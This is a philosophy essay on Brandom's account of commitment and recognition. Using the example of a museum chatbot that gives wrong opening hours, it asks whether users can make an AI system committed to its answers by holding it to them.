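# Reciprocal recognition and whether users can commit an AI system by treating it as committed

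## What does it mean to say that commitments depend on how people treat one another?

When a person makes a claim or a promise, others may ask for reasons, point out that the claim was false, or complain that the promise was not kept. Philosophers call being answerable in this way a commitment. Normative pragmatism is the view that people become bound by norms by holding one another to them, and the American philosopher Robert Brandom has built one of its most elaborate versions. In his later work, a commitment exists only between parties who recognize each other. Chatbots are an awkward case for this theory because users often treat a chatbot as bound by what it wrote earlier, but it is far from clear that the chatbot treats its users as anything in return.

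Suppose a user asks the chatbot on a museum's website about opening hours, and it replies, "Yes, we open at ten on Monday". On Monday the user travels to the museum, finds the door shut, and types to the chatbot, "You told me it was open". If the user had telephoned instead and a clerk had given the same answer, the morning would still have been wasted and the complaint would be the same. But it would have an obvious target, because the clerk gave the answer and it would be up to her to explain, apologize or show that she was right. It is much less clear whether the complaint has a target when the user types it to the chatbot.

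### Statuses and attitudes

Commitment is the status of being answerable for a claim or a course of action. The clerk's answer is mainly a claim about Monday. If she had added "I'll keep a ticket for you", she would also be answerable for a course of action. Entitlement is the status of being justified or permitted in a claim or action. The clerk is entitled to her answer if she has looked at the week's schedule. If she guessed, she is not entitled to it but is just as committed to it, which is why the user has grounds to be annoyed.

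Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison cannot be right and doubts that commitment is a properly normative notion. The comparison fits the guessing clerk poorly. Whatever is obligatory is usually understood to be permitted too, but she has a commitment without the entitlement to it. It is safer to rely on answerability than on the analogy.

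Commitment and entitlement are normative statuses, which concern what someone is in fact answerable for or justified in. A normative attitude is taking someone, oneself included, to have such a status, whether in words or in practice. Brandom (2019) sorts these attitudes by direction in his Vienna lectures, *Recollection and Recognition*. Attributing a commitment means taking someone else to have it, and acknowledging one means taking it on oneself. The user attributes a commitment by writing "You told me it was open", and the clerk acknowledges it if she replies "I did, I'm sorry, I was looking at the wrong week".

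Both attitudes can be unspoken. The user might attribute a commitment simply by relying on the answer and setting out for the museum, but people also rely on barometer readings and do not hold the barometer to account when it rains. The complaint is better evidence of attribution than the journey, because in complaining the user asks something of the addressee.

Acknowledging a status is more than attributing it to a person who happens to be oneself. Suppose the clerk reads on a notice that whoever sits at desk two on Saturdays is responsible for the opening hours. She agrees, but doesn't notice that desk two is hers. She has attributed a responsibility to herself without acknowledging it. Brandom compares this to the difference between saying "I" and picking oneself out by a description that turns out to fit.

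The theory requires that statuses can differ from attitudes, so that what someone is committed to can differ from what people take her to be committed to. The user may have confused two museums and so attribute to the clerk a commitment she does not have. A commitment can also have consequences that nobody has recognized. Brandom's *Modernity, Alienation, and Language* gives the example of a pen. Someone who calls the pen copper is committed to its melting at 1085°C, even if he knows nothing about metals, because what he said cannot be true unless that is true too. Similarly, if the Monday in question is a public holiday, the clerk has committed herself to the museum's opening on a public holiday, even if she never thought about the holiday.

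Brandom describes this as a division of labor. The clerk decides which sentence to utter, and by uttering it she licenses other people to hold her responsible. She does not decide what the sentence commits her to. Her listeners and the wider community of speakers have a say in that, and may understand its consequences differently than she does. They don't have the final say either, because their agreement can't change the melting point of copper or unlock the museum's door.

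### Three claims about dependence

If a commitment can go beyond what anyone thinks about it, the claim that it depends on how people treat one another needs explaining. That claim can mean three different things. Let C stand for "the clerk is committed to the museum's opening at ten on Monday".

- **Dependence:** no attitude, no status. If nobody ever took the clerk to be committed, and she did not take herself to be, C would be false.
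- **Institution:** some set of attitudes A₁, …, Aₙ is such that, when all of them are in place, C is true. Together they bring the status into existence.
- **Institution by a single attitude:** the same, with n = 1. One attitude, held by one party, makes C true whatever anyone else thinks.

Attitudes are necessary for commitments that depend on them and sufficient for commitments they institute, so a person can consistently accept dependence and deny institution. In Brandom's example, modern people expect those who impose rules on them to justify the rules, and may regard a rule as binding only if the people under it can accept it as legitimate. Their acceptance is then necessary, but it does not follow that it created the rule. The claim that attitudes institute a commitment also leaves open how many attitudes are needed and whose they must be. For instance, an offer and an acceptance may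 be enough to make a bet, though an offer alone is not.

The idea that commitments depend on how people treat one another developed fairly late. Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, a draft chapter of his book on Hegel, begins with an older picture in which obligations come from a superior's commands and superiority is a plain fact about the world. Hobbes based God's right to command on irresistible power, and Locke based it on God's having made the creatures who must obey. In 1672, Samuel Pufendorf objected that strength alone obligates nobody. The subordinate must also have received some extraordinary good from the superior or have agreed to submit. With the second option, consent, a status began to depend on an attitude. Leibniz argued in 1706 that if a superior needs some entitlement to give commands, explaining that entitlement by another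 command is circular.

On Brandom's reading, Kant thinks a single attitude can institute a status. A rational being makes itself responsible just by taking itself to be responsible. Brandom calls an attitude with this power "constitutive". He follows Hegel in thinking that Kant was right that attitudes institute statuses but wrong that one party's attitude could do it alone. The attitude in Kant's case is an acknowledgment of one's own responsibility, whereas the user's complaint attributes a commitment to the system. Whether an attribution could suffice by itself is a separate question with its own arguments.

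The distinctions matter because it is easy to conflate them and argue that, since commitments depend on how people treat one another and users treat chatbots as committed, chatbots are committed. This argument succeeds only if the users' attitudes are all that commitment requires. Dependence alone does not support the conclusion, just as plants' need for water does not show that a watered plant will live. Institution does not support it either until someone has specified which attitudes institute a commitment and shown that all of them are present.

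### Brandom and his two accounts

Brandom is best known for inferentialism, the view that the meaning of an expression lies in its role in reasoning: what follows from a sentence that contains it, what would justify that sentence, and what the sentence rules out. A speaker who calls an animal a reptile has to accept that it is a vertebrate and is not entitled to call it a rodent as well. In *Précis of A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom (2020) adds that people can and do hold incompatible commitments of this kind. The incompatibility affects what they are entitled to claim and obliges them to give something up.

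On this theory, a word gets its meaning from inferences, and for the speaker these inferences are commitments taken on by using the word. Brandom traces this idea to Kant, for whom making a judgment means taking on the tasks of drawing its consequences, having reasons for it, and dropping whatever conflicts with it. If the museum's chatbot could not be answerable for "we open at ten", then on this theory any meaning the sentence has must come from the people who read it and from the practice in which its words are used.

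Brandom sets out the social side of this picture in two books. *Making It Explicit* (1994) describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each participant keeps track of what everyone, including himself, is committed and entitled to, and each assertion changes the score. When the clerk gives her answer, the user adds a commitment to her account. When he finds the door shut, he withdraws any entitlement he had credited her with and demands a response. *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), a reading of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, centers on recognition. It argues that participants have the standing to keep score on one another because they grant one another that standing.

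How much the two books differ is debatable. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* essay *Systems of Philosophy* stresses continuity, noting that Brandom had been teaching Hegel alongside his own philosophy in graduate seminars since 1980 and that both works treat meaning as normative. One can read the recognition model as a replacement for scorekeeping or as its foundation. The choice matters for chatbots because a reader who has only the scorekeeping picture in mind may suppose that a commitment exists as soon as somebody enters it in the score. The later book rules this out, since it makes the scorekeeper's authority depend partly on the party whose score he keeps.

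### What is on the other side of the chat window

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then train it further, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes the rest. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training rewrites the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that hold its knowledge, rather than adding a polite filter over a neutral core. To produce a reply, software selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Apart from its weights, which stay fixed during use, the model can draw only on its context window, which typically contains some instructions from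 the operator, any documents the software has fetched, and the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" and explains that each reply becomes part of the input for later ones. The model itself retains nothing between calls, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A chatbot can greet a returning user by name because other software stored the name and put it back into the text.

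Much therefore depends on what the museum's software gives the model on Monday. If the earlier conversation is still in the context window, the model generates its reply to the complaint from text that includes the sentence "Yes, we open at ten on Monday." If the user has started a new chat and the product stores nothing, the model has only the user's word that the sentence existed. This alone does not show that the model is free of a commitment, since the clerk would still be committed if she forgot the call. But it does affect what could count as the model acknowledging a commitment.

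It is also unclear whom the user is addressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and mentions customer-service chatbots that one company designs and another company's model powers. The museum's chatbot may involve the museum, a software firm and a model developer, and the "we" in "we open at ten" presumably refers to the museum. On the proxy account, the chatbot's words are speech acts of the people or company behind it, so the museum made the claim and should answer for it. This account may well be correct, and it would settle who owes the user an apology, but it would not settle whether the model has any commitment of its own.

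### The question

Two more terms are needed to put that question exactly. General recognition is treating another as having the authority to help create statuses by attributing and acknowledging them. When it runs in both directions between the same two parties, it is reciprocal recognition. On Brandom's later account, the clerk is committed because four conditions hold:

1. The user recognizes the clerk as someone who can bind herself and hold others to things.
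2. The clerk recognizes the user in the same way.
3. The user attributes to her the commitment about Monday.
4. The clerk acknowledges it.

If a model takes the clerk's place, the user's two conditions may still hold. They don't always, since a person can scold a vending machine without granting it any authority, but some users seem to mean "You told me" just as they would with the clerk. It is more doubtful that the model's two conditions hold. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) maintains that all the normative activity in such exchanges is on the human side. When only the user's two conditions hold, the case is a one-sided attribution.

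The question has two parts. Does a language model recognize its user and acknowledge the commitment the user attributes to it? If not, can the user's recognition and attribution alone create that commitment?

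## Could users' attributions be enough on their own?

The best case for answering yes comes from *Making It Explicit*, Brandom's book on conversation as scorekeeping. Brandom explains commitment by starting with attribution, which is what other people do when they hold someone to a commitment. He then defines undertaking a commitment as doing something that entitles others to attribute it. This definition leaves out what the person understood or intended, and whether they accept the result.

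### Taking the Queen's shilling

Brandom's model is a recruiting custom in eighteenth-century Britain, under which a man enlisted by taking a shilling from a recruiting officer. Recruiters exploited the custom by handing coins to men too drunk to know what they were taking. On Brandom's analysis, such a man undertook a commitment by taking the coin because doing so entitled the authorities to treat him as enlisted, and to court-martial him if he went home. This was true even if he believed the officer was buying him a drink.

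Brandom starts here because he wants to explain the content of thoughts through commitments, so he cannot assume that a person must grasp a thought such as "I am joining up" before having any commitment at all. Holding somebody to something can begin as behavior. *Making It Explicit* describes an imaginary community in which only people who carry a leaf from a particular tree may enter a certain hut. If someone enters without one, the others may beat him with sticks. They may also treat him as no longer permitted to attend a festival, a penalty that is itself a change in his normative status. The community can impose either penalty without having a word for "permitted".

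Courts and penalties are prominent in these examples. *Keep score and punish* (2020) objects that Brandom uses responsibility to explain why norms bind, and that this encourages a moralizing and legalistic picture of their force. Anyone applying the model to chatbots has a practical reason to share this worry, because nobody can court-martial a chatbot. Any penalty would have to be like exclusion from the festival, which changes what the offender is entitled to do.

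Brandom later remarked that he had pushed this purely social sense of responsibility as far as it would go. In his later recognition model, having a status requires acknowledging it as well as having others attribute it. The earlier account is still worth testing separately because it requires less of a chatbot. On the earlier account, whoever answers a museum visitor's question with "Yes, we open at ten on Monday" entitles the visitor to hold them to it. The chatbot gave that answer, so it has undertaken a commitment. Its failure to understand this, if it does fail, is no more of an excuse than the recruit's drunkenness.

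### Keeping score on the museum's chatbot

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, gives a simple version of scorekeeping, in which the score is a list of each player's commitments, with a star beside those to which the player is entitled. Players can challenge and retract assertions as well as make them. With the user as scorekeeper, the chatbot's list changes like this:

1. The chatbot answers "Yes, we open at ten on Monday". The user enters this claim, along with whatever he takes to follow from it, for instance that the museum is not closed all day on Monday. He stars both, because speakers in this game are entitled to their assertions by default until somebody challenges them.
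2. The user tells a friend to meet him at the museum at ten. If she asks how he knows, he can refer her to the chatbot. His own entitlement now rests on the chatbot's.
3. On Monday he finds the door shut and types "You told me it was open". This is a challenge, because it brings in a claim that is incompatible with the chatbot's, and he is entitled to that claim, having stood in front of the door. He may have stopped crediting the chatbot with entitlement as soon as he saw the door, but he now withdraws the star openly. The commitment stays on the list.
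4. The chatbot may produce something in support of its answer, such as the museum's published timetable. The user could then restore the star while still thinking the answer false, as he might for a clerk who had read from an old schedule. If the chatbot retracts the answer, he deletes it and its consequences. If it does neither, it remains committed to something to which it is not entitled.

Only that last state attracts a sanction. In the mildest case, the user stops passing on what the chatbot tells him.

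The user can go through all four steps without knowing how the chatbot produced its answer. MacFarlane points out that the sanction does not depend on how a player came to be committed without entitlement. The lists also do not record the grounds on which anyone makes a claim. In his example, Tom is challenged on his claim that an apple is ripe and defends it by saying that it is a Winesap and it's red. The defense succeeds even if Tom did not infer the one claim from the other and sees no connection between them. MacFarlane intends this as a criticism, since Brandom wants the game to explain what inferring is, but a defender of the yes answer can use it. If the score does not depend on whether Tom reasoned his way to his claim, it is hard to see why it should depend on whether the chatbot did.

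However, all of these changes are to the user's own list. He could keep much the same list for a printed notice with the wrong opening hours on it, at least until a reply is due. So the coherence of his score does not show that it is correct.

### Attributions made and attributions properly made

On Brandom's definition, taking the coin entitles others to attribute the commitment, which they may or may not go on to do. This leaves two accounts of commitment to choose between:

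- X is committed to p if and only if someone attributes to X a commitment to p.
- X is committed to p if and only if it would be proper to attribute to X a commitment to p.

On the first account, users' attributions are enough, because the commitment consists in them. But this is hard to believe, because it implies that a recruiting officer who mistook a bystander for the man who took the coin would thereby enlist the bystander. It also implies that a commitment nobody has noticed, such as the one about the copper pen's melting point, does not exist until some listener thinks of it.

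Brandom holds the second view, so for him a particular user's attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chatbot's commitment. If the chatbot is committed, that is because its answer made it proper to attribute the commitment, whether or not the user did so.

The word "proper" is itself normative, so the second account does not explain norms in norm-free terms. Brandom accepts this and says it is "norms all the way down", because attributing is something people can do correctly or incorrectly, and so is correcting someone else's attribution. Lauer (2009) has reservations about how the book reaches this view. He checks at each stage of its account whether it has met the condition of adequacy for such a project, and finds that it has apparently not done so anywhere near the point where Brandom claims success. He thinks the book can still be defended, but only with quite dramatic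 changes to its official account of what it is doing.

Unlike baseball, conversation has no official scorer to settle whether an attribution is proper. Each participant assesses other people's attributions from inside the conversation, in the light of his own commitments, and others may assess his assessments in turn. Brandom also rejects the view that an attribution is proper if most people would agree with it, because that would make the community infallible.

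Suppose the friend has also arrived at the shut door. The user is annoyed with the chatbot, but his friend thinks this is silly, because she sees the chatbot as like an out-of-date notice and blames the museum. If commitments consisted in actual attributions, the chatbot would be committed relative to him but not relative to her, and they would have nothing to argue about. Some commitments are relative to a person. A promise to the user would give him a claim that his friend lacks. But she could agree that someone had made him that promise, whereas here she denies that the chatbot has bound itself to him. They disagree about whether his attribution is proper, and making the attribution doesn't show that he is right.

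### How attributors can be wrong

If attitudes institute statuses, it may seem puzzling that the people who have the attitudes can be wrong about the statuses. *Making It Explicit* deals with this by having every scorekeeper track both what a speaker acknowledges and what she is committed to given the facts as the scorekeeper sees them. Ordinary language can mark the difference. Suppose a clerk says the museum will open on Monday, overlooking that Monday is a public holiday. The user can report that she claimed the museum would open on Monday, and she will agree. He can also report that she claimed, of a public holiday, that the museum would open on it, which she may not have realized.

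Others draw the same distinction when they keep score on him, so he can be wrong too. On this view, objectivity is a feature that all the participants' perspectives share. Everyone distinguishes being right from seeming right, although no two people draw the line in quite the same place. A critic may feel that this describes belief in objective correctness without showing that there is any. Still, it rules out the idea that making an attribution guarantees that it is true.

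In *Heroism and Magnanimity*, a later text, Brandom explicitly rules this out. He writes that attitudes institute statuses, but that this does not make statuses just "whatever the attitudes take them to be". He warns that the word "institute" can suggest that attitudes have total authority over statuses and no responsibility to them, a mistake he finds in Hegel's figure of the Master. A user who could commit a chatbot simply by taking it to be committed would have that kind of authority.

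Someone who answers yes could grant all of this and appeal to the practice rather than to the individual user. What a claim about copper commits a speaker to depends partly on copper, but whether taking a coin counts as joining up seems to depend only on what people do. It came to count because recruiters and courts treated it that way. If enough users hold chatbots to their answers for long enough, perhaps giving an answer will come to count as undertaking a commitment even when a chatbot gives it. Individual users could still make mistakes, but together they would have created the standard that determines which attributions are proper. This argument is much better than the appeal to one user's complaint.

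The view that users' attributions are enough runs into difficulty over who or what can take part in a practice. Suppose the recruiter puts the shilling that marks enlistment into a horse's mouth, and everybody, including the court, agrees that the horse has enlisted. They can put it on the rolls and punish it for desertion, but it would be odd to conclude that the horse has broken an undertaking. The drunk man who took the shilling did not understand what was happening either, but in the morning someone can tell him what he has done. He can then serve, protest or run away, knowing that others think he has a duty. The players in *Making It Explicit* are all scorekeepers, who keep track of commitments, and Brandom denies that a parrot that squawks "red" at red things is making a claim, because it does not grasp what follows from a thing's being red.

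The museum's chatbot may be much more like the man than the horse, since it answers the complaint, apologizes and gives a different opening time. But if these responses are what makes it proper to attribute a commitment to the chatbot, then users' attributions are not enough on their own, and one has to look at what the responses amount to. If the responses are irrelevant, it is unclear why attributions would not be enough to enlist the horse too.

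### Derivative and original intentionality

Even when it is proper to attribute a commitment to a system, we can ask what the system gets from the attribution. The last chapter of *Making It Explicit* approaches this question by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality (the way thoughts and sentences are about things).

Someone watching a chess program might explain a move by saying that the program wants to save its queen and thinks the bishop is a threat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as though it has beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. For Dennett, having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. Brandom thinks this may be a fair account of simple systems but cannot be a complete account. The person watching the program must already have contentful thoughts to attribute any. If her thoughts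 also got their content from an interpreter, that interpreter would need another one, and so on without end.

Intentionality that a system has only through an interpreter's attributions is derivative. Original intentionality does not depend on an outside interpreter, and Brandom locates it in communities whose members keep score on one another. Everyone who attributes commitments also has commitments that others attribute to them. The contents of their claims come from this practice, not from an onlooker. According to *Making It Explicit*, no individual could have original intentionality alone.

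An outsider can also interpret a community. An anthropologist might watch the inhabitants of an island and conclude that some of the noises they make are assertions. Her interpretation is more complicated than the chess spectator's, because she attributes to the islanders a practice of attributing commitments to one another, while the spectator attributes beliefs to the program. If she is right, the islanders already had this practice before she arrived.

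When only the user's two conditions hold, his attribution gives the model the derivative kind. He is in the same position toward the chatbot as the spectator is toward the chess program. Brandom regards making a claim as undertaking a commitment, so if the content of the chatbot's claim about Monday derives from the user, the commitment does too. The attribution may be useful, and some ways of making it may be better than others. For example, what the chatbot wrote supports "it is committed to opening at ten" but not "it is committed to closing at ten." But the user can get the content right in this sense even if the chatbot isn't answerable to anyone, just as a spectator can be right about which piece the chess program "wants" to save without supposing that the program owes her an explanation.

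The same chapter contains an idea that might seem to help the other side, which Brandom calls a "collapse of levels" in his *Week 12 notes* on the chapter. Until then, the book has distinguished the interpreter, who observes from outside like an anthropologist, from the practitioners she describes. By the end, the practitioners have acquired the vocabulary to ascribe attitudes to one another and to talk about norms, so they can say about themselves what she has been saying about them. She has been making sense of them by comparing their claims with her own commitments, which is also how they treat each other, so interpreting them no longer differs in any important way from talking with them.

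A defender of the yes answer could argue that the same goes for the user. On this view, he has joined a conversation with the chatbot by interpreting it as a speaker, and the commitments he attributes to it are as original as any others. But Brandom collapses the difference between watching scorekeepers and being one of them. The islanders already kept score on one another, and the anthropologist's arrival only added another player. If the chatbot does not keep score, the user has not found a second player, and he cannot make it one by interpreting it well or keeping score more carefully himself.

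None of this depends on what the chatbot is made of. The opening chapter of *Making It Explicit* allows that digital computers could turn out to count as "us". A model that did keep score on its users would differ from the chess program, but because of what the model does rather than what its users attribute to it.

### Whether commitment is a normative notion

Everyone in this dispute has assumed that entering a commitment on a party's list means making a normative judgment about that party. Laurier doubts that *Making It Explicit* justifies this assumption. Commitments do not seem to give people reasons in the way that entitlements do. If a man is committed to killing his neighbor because he said he would, it is far from obvious that he has any reason to do it. Brandom suggests that being committed to an action could mean not being entitled to omit it, but Laurier shows that this definition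 is too strong. It would mean that a person with two incompatible commitments could never be entitled to carry out either, and Brandom accepts that he might be entitled to carry out one.

Laurier's main argument concerns how commitments relate to one another. On Brandom's account, anyone committed to the sky's being red is also committed to its not being blue. Laurier observes that having the first commitment without the second would be impossible, not irrational, so the relation between them is not a norm that anybody follows or breaks. A norm applies only to acknowledging commitments, because someone who acknowledges the first and refuses to acknowledge the second is being irrational. Laurier tentatively concludes that the status of being committed explains little, and that an account of this sort should begin with acts of acknowledgment. It could not then use statuses to explain those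 acts.

If that is correct, an account that starts from attribution starts from the wrong attitude. A user who adds "the museum opens at ten on Monday" to the chatbot's list must also add "the museum is not closed all day on Monday", but so far this constrains only the user's own bookkeeping. The chatbot can be irrational only if it acknowledges the first claim and resists the second, which requires that it be able to acknowledge claims.

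Brandom can reply that Laurier is looking at relations among the commitments of a single speaker, whereas the norm in the museum case holds between two parties. Because the clerk is committed, the user may challenge her, and if she cannot show that she is entitled to her answer, she is open to sanction. Laurier considers a similar point, that one can always ask for the reasons behind a commitment, but he is not sure that it is enough, since one can ask for the reasons behind actions too. But if people may demand reasons for an action, they can also assess it normatively, so this comparison hardly shows that commitments are not normative. The reply does raise a problem for anyone who wants attribution to suffice. It places the normative force of a commitment in the demands that others may make of the committed party, and it is difficult to explain what such a demand is without considering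 whether that party can meet or refuse it.

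## Why does the recognition account require attitudes from both sides?

The drunk man who took the Queen's shilling had no say in whether he had enlisted. Brandom's account in *A Spirit of Trust* would give him one, because it makes a person responsible for something only if she takes responsibility for it and somebody else holds her to it. Brandom takes this view from Hegel, who was correcting Kant's reliance on the person's own acceptance alone.

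### Kant's model

Suppose the museum clerk takes herself to be committed to the museum's opening at ten on Monday. On Kant's model, that is enough to commit her. She has the authority to make herself responsible, which Kant calls autonomy, and she can exercise it without anything from the person on the phone.

Kant does not forget about other people, however. He thinks they have a duty to respect one another's autonomy, and Brandom analyzes this duty into five layers in which statuses alternate with attitudes. From the bottom up, they are:

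1. The clerk is responsible for the claim about Monday (a status).
2. She became responsible by acknowledging the responsibility (an attitude).
3. She had the authority to become responsible in this way (a status).
4. Other people attribute that authority to her, which is what respecting her amounts to (an attitude).
5. They have a duty to do so (a status).

Other people's attitudes matter only at the fourth layer, and nothing below it depends on them. If every caller treated the clerk as a talking timetable, they would wrong her, but she would still have her authority and still be committed. Nobody's attitudes create the authority in the third layer or the duty in the fifth. For Kant, both come with being a rational creature.

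Hegel, as Brandom reads him, changes the model by holding that attitudes create every normative status, including the authority to bind oneself, and that one party's attitudes can never do this alone. On this view, people's respect for the clerk is part of what gives her authority, rather than something they owe to an authority she already has. Brandom calls this more powerful kind of respect "recognition".

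One could accept the second change without the first, by holding that a promise needs another person to take it up but that any rational adult can make promises whatever others think of her. The first change is much more ambitious, and it causes most of the account's problems.

### The Master

Hegel depicts the attempt to create statuses single-handedly in his story of the Master and the servant. The Master claims authority over the servant and admits no responsibility to him. The servant recognizes the Master, but the Master does not recognize the servant as having any authority. So the Master gets his recognition from someone he believes has no authority to give it.

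Russon (2020), in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, distinguishes the desire for recognition from other desires, such as hunger. A hungry animal wants food and eats it, but someone who wants recognition wants an attitude from another being, which must therefore be able to have attitudes toward others. Russon thinks Brandom has shown that this desire inherently involves a demand for reciprocity, so that people who practice unequal recognition violate a norm implicit in their own behavior. People commonly act as if their status were natural, or as if they could settle it by themselves, but in Russon's view this only hides the attitudes it depends on.

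Brandom finds the Master's idea of authority in pre-Kantian theories of law. These theories drew on the ancient idea of the great chain of being, which ranks everything from God through angels, kings and commoners down to minerals. In 1672, Richard Cumberland made God's right to command depend on his benevolence as well as his power to punish. God's benevolence is presumably a matter of fact, like his power, but it also involves aiming at his creatures' good. Cumberland had therefore made a normative attitude one of the conditions for being a superior.

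The Master in the story cannot win the respect he craves, but this does not clearly show that he lacks authority, because a man can be in charge without winning it. A better argument starts from the servant's lack of standing. If the servant cannot hold the Master to anything, nothing the servant does counts as correcting him, and the Master's authority extends exactly as far as he thinks it does. He has power, but it is hard to see what makes it authority. The same argument applies to Kant's clerk, although she commands nobody. If she becomes committed just by taking herself to be committed, she has authority over her own commitments and does not answer to anyone for getting them right.

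### Completing an attitude

Brandom calls a status "virtual" when it exists only as the object of somebody's attitude (the word has nothing to do with computers here). If a caller wrongly believes that the clerk promised to keep a ticket for him, her obligation to keep it is virtual. A status is actual when the person really has it. On Kant's model, the clerk can make a virtual responsibility actual by acknowledging it. On Hegel's, it stays virtual until she acknowledges it and someone else attributes it to her. Authority works the same way. The clerk can claim the authority to waive the entrance fee, but she has it only if others whom she recognizes treat her as having it.

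The complementing attitude must also come from the right sort of party, so Brandom distinguishes two kinds of recognition. Specific recognition concerns a particular status, such as the clerk's commitment about Monday. General recognition concerns her authority to help create statuses at all. The caller has general recognition for the clerk before she tells him anything, and he must keep it after she turns out to be wrong, or he would have no reason to complain to her. General recognition must also be mutual, because the clerk has this authority only if someone she recognizes also recognizes her.

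Putting these requirements together gives a formula for any status S:

On the recognition account, a party has a status, such as being committed to something, if and only if some other party attributes that status to it, it acknowledges the status, and the two parties recognize each other generally.

In symbols, with R(X, Y) for "X generally recognizes Y":

S(Y) ⟺ ∃X ≠ Y: R(X, Y) ∧ R(Y, X) ∧ Attributes(X, Y, S) ∧ Acknowledges(Y, S)

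The right-hand side contains the four conditions, and the kind of failure depends on which ones are dropped. In one such failure, a man boasts at dinner that he will visit every museum in the country by Christmas, but his friends know him, and none of them takes him to have committed himself.

| Condition | Clerk's answer | One-sided attribution | Boast nobody credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X generally recognizes Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
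| 2. Y generally recognizes X | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. X attributes the commitment to Y | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Y acknowledges the commitment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is Y committed? | Yes | No | No |

The friends could attribute the commitment to him without believing he will carry it out, since people often hold someone to a promise they expect him to break. Attribution depends on whether they would consider him accountable in January.

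The clerk whose Monday is a public holiday never acknowledged a commitment to opening on a public holiday, and the caller may not have attributed one to her. Read strictly, the formula implies that she has no such commitment, but Brandom insists that she does. So he has to apply the four conditions only to the claim she made and let its content determine what else she is committed to. The parties' attitudes then create the commitment but don't settle everything it involves.

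The formula also requires only that some X exist, so if the caller hangs up and forgets the conversation, a colleague who overheard the clerk's answer might still hold her to it. Two people are enough for a community of this kind, though Brandom allows for much larger ones.

A status that two people have made actual concerns others as well. On Brandom's account, part of recognizing the clerk is taking it that everyone, not just oneself, has to treat the statuses she helps to create as real. A friend of the caller who recognizes the clerk therefore can't dismiss her commitment as a private matter between the two of them. Brandom infers that anyone who recognizes a person is committed to recognizing whomever that person recognizes:

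If R(X, Y) and R(Y, Z), then X ought to recognize Z.

If X recognizes Y, and Y recognizes Z, then X is committed to recognizing Z. This principle is about what people owe, since X may not actually recognize Z. When Z is X, it implies that two people who recognize each other are each committed to recognizing themselves. This fits Hegel's claim that self-consciousness is social, since a person comes to count as a self in her own eyes through someone else.

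The principle looks too strong when somebody recognizes the wrong thing. A user who generally recognized the museum's chatbot would commit his friend to recognizing it too, just because she recognizes him. She regards the chatbot as like an out-of-date notice, and it is hard to believe that she owes it recognition because he recognizes it. Brandom could restrict the principle to cases where recognition is returned, or let her object that the user was mistaken. But even the unrestricted principle commits only the friend, not the chatbot. It commits her to thinking that actual statuses would result if the chatbot did reciprocate and acknowledge.

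### Being right and seeming right

The case for condition 4, acknowledgment, comes from Kant. If attribution were enough, a caller who had confused two museums could make the clerk responsible for a commitment that somebody else had made. Requiring her acknowledgment doesn't let the clerk give the opening hours and then escape the commitment by refusing to acknowledge it, because acknowledgment need not be explicit. Brandom allows that people acknowledge responsibilities implicitly, just by talking and acting intentionally, so the clerk acknowledged hers when she gave the answer. If she disowns the commitment on Monday, she is trying to get out of one she already has.

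Attribution (condition 3) has a different justification. Brandom takes it from Wittgenstein's point that if whatever seems right to me is right, there is no question of right or wrong. By December, the man who boasted at dinner has visited thirty museums, and he decides that small ones never counted. If he alone judges what he committed himself to, he is correct and has kept his word. He would also have been correct if he had stopped at three, so he could not have failed to keep the commitment, and it did not bind him to anything.

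Brandom's copper example suggests that experts could also judge. In the version Graves (2020) quotes in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, a speaker calls a coin copper, and his community has entrusted the word "copper" to metallurgists. They will hold him to the metal's melting point and won't let him claim that the coin is an electrical insulator. Brandom calls this administering the content of the commitment. In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel’s Idealism*, he faults Kant for not explaining how ordinary concepts come to have definite rules, or where people get these concepts. The division of labor between speaker and metallurgist is meant to supply that explanation.

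Graves argues that a speaker's own consistency cannot take the place of other people's attitudes. A man who borrows money on a false promise can carry out his plan with perfect consistency, so requiring a person's commitments to fit together does not rule out enough. Graves thinks Brandom's social account improves on this for claims about objects, because it explains how the way things are can make a claim correct or incorrect. He doubts that it explains moral obligation. If the clerk promises to keep a ticket, other people may be able to tell her what keeping a ticket involves, but Graves would still ask why she is obliged to do it.

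The coin example also supports a weaker conclusion than Brandom needs. It shows that the committed party cannot have the only say, but not that every commitment needs an actual attributor. The metallurgists maintain the standards for using the word "copper", and the speaker relies on them whenever he uses it, but they have probably never heard of him. An English speaker alone on an island who declares that a coin is copper also seems to be committed to its having copper's melting point, although nobody is there to attribute anything to him. Yet Brandom says that someone else must actually hold the subject responsible, not just be in a position to. He might reply that a standing practice of holding speakers to their words already counts as attributing commitments to each of them, but this stretches the idea of attribution a long way.

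That leaves general recognition. Brandom thinks acknowledging a commitment is empty unless you authorize someone to hold you to it. If the clerk granted her callers no standing to complain, their complaints would mean nothing to her, and she would be back in the position of the man who decides that small museums never counted. This is the reason for condition 2. Condition 1 follows because a caller who holds her to her answer treats it as something she had the authority to commit herself to, whereas he would treat a barometer's reading as a sign of the weather.

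### How later decisions fix content

Other people keep authority over a commitment after someone undertakes it. Brandom models this on case law, as Lewis (2018) explains in *Hegel and the Ethics of Brandom's Metaphysics*. A judge who decides whether a legal concept applies to a new case defers to earlier decisions, and her own decision helps determine what the concept means. Later judges then decide whether she got it right and whether to treat her ruling as a precedent. Each judge has authority over the concept and is answerable to the others for how she uses it.

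Suppose that on Monday the museum's café is serving lunch but the galleries are shut. The clerk says her answer was true, because the museum was open. Her colleagues look back at how they have used the word and find that last winter, when builders had closed the galleries, they told callers the museum was closed even though the café was busy. They conclude that her answer was false. In doing so, they make the word a little more definite for the next person who answers the telephone.

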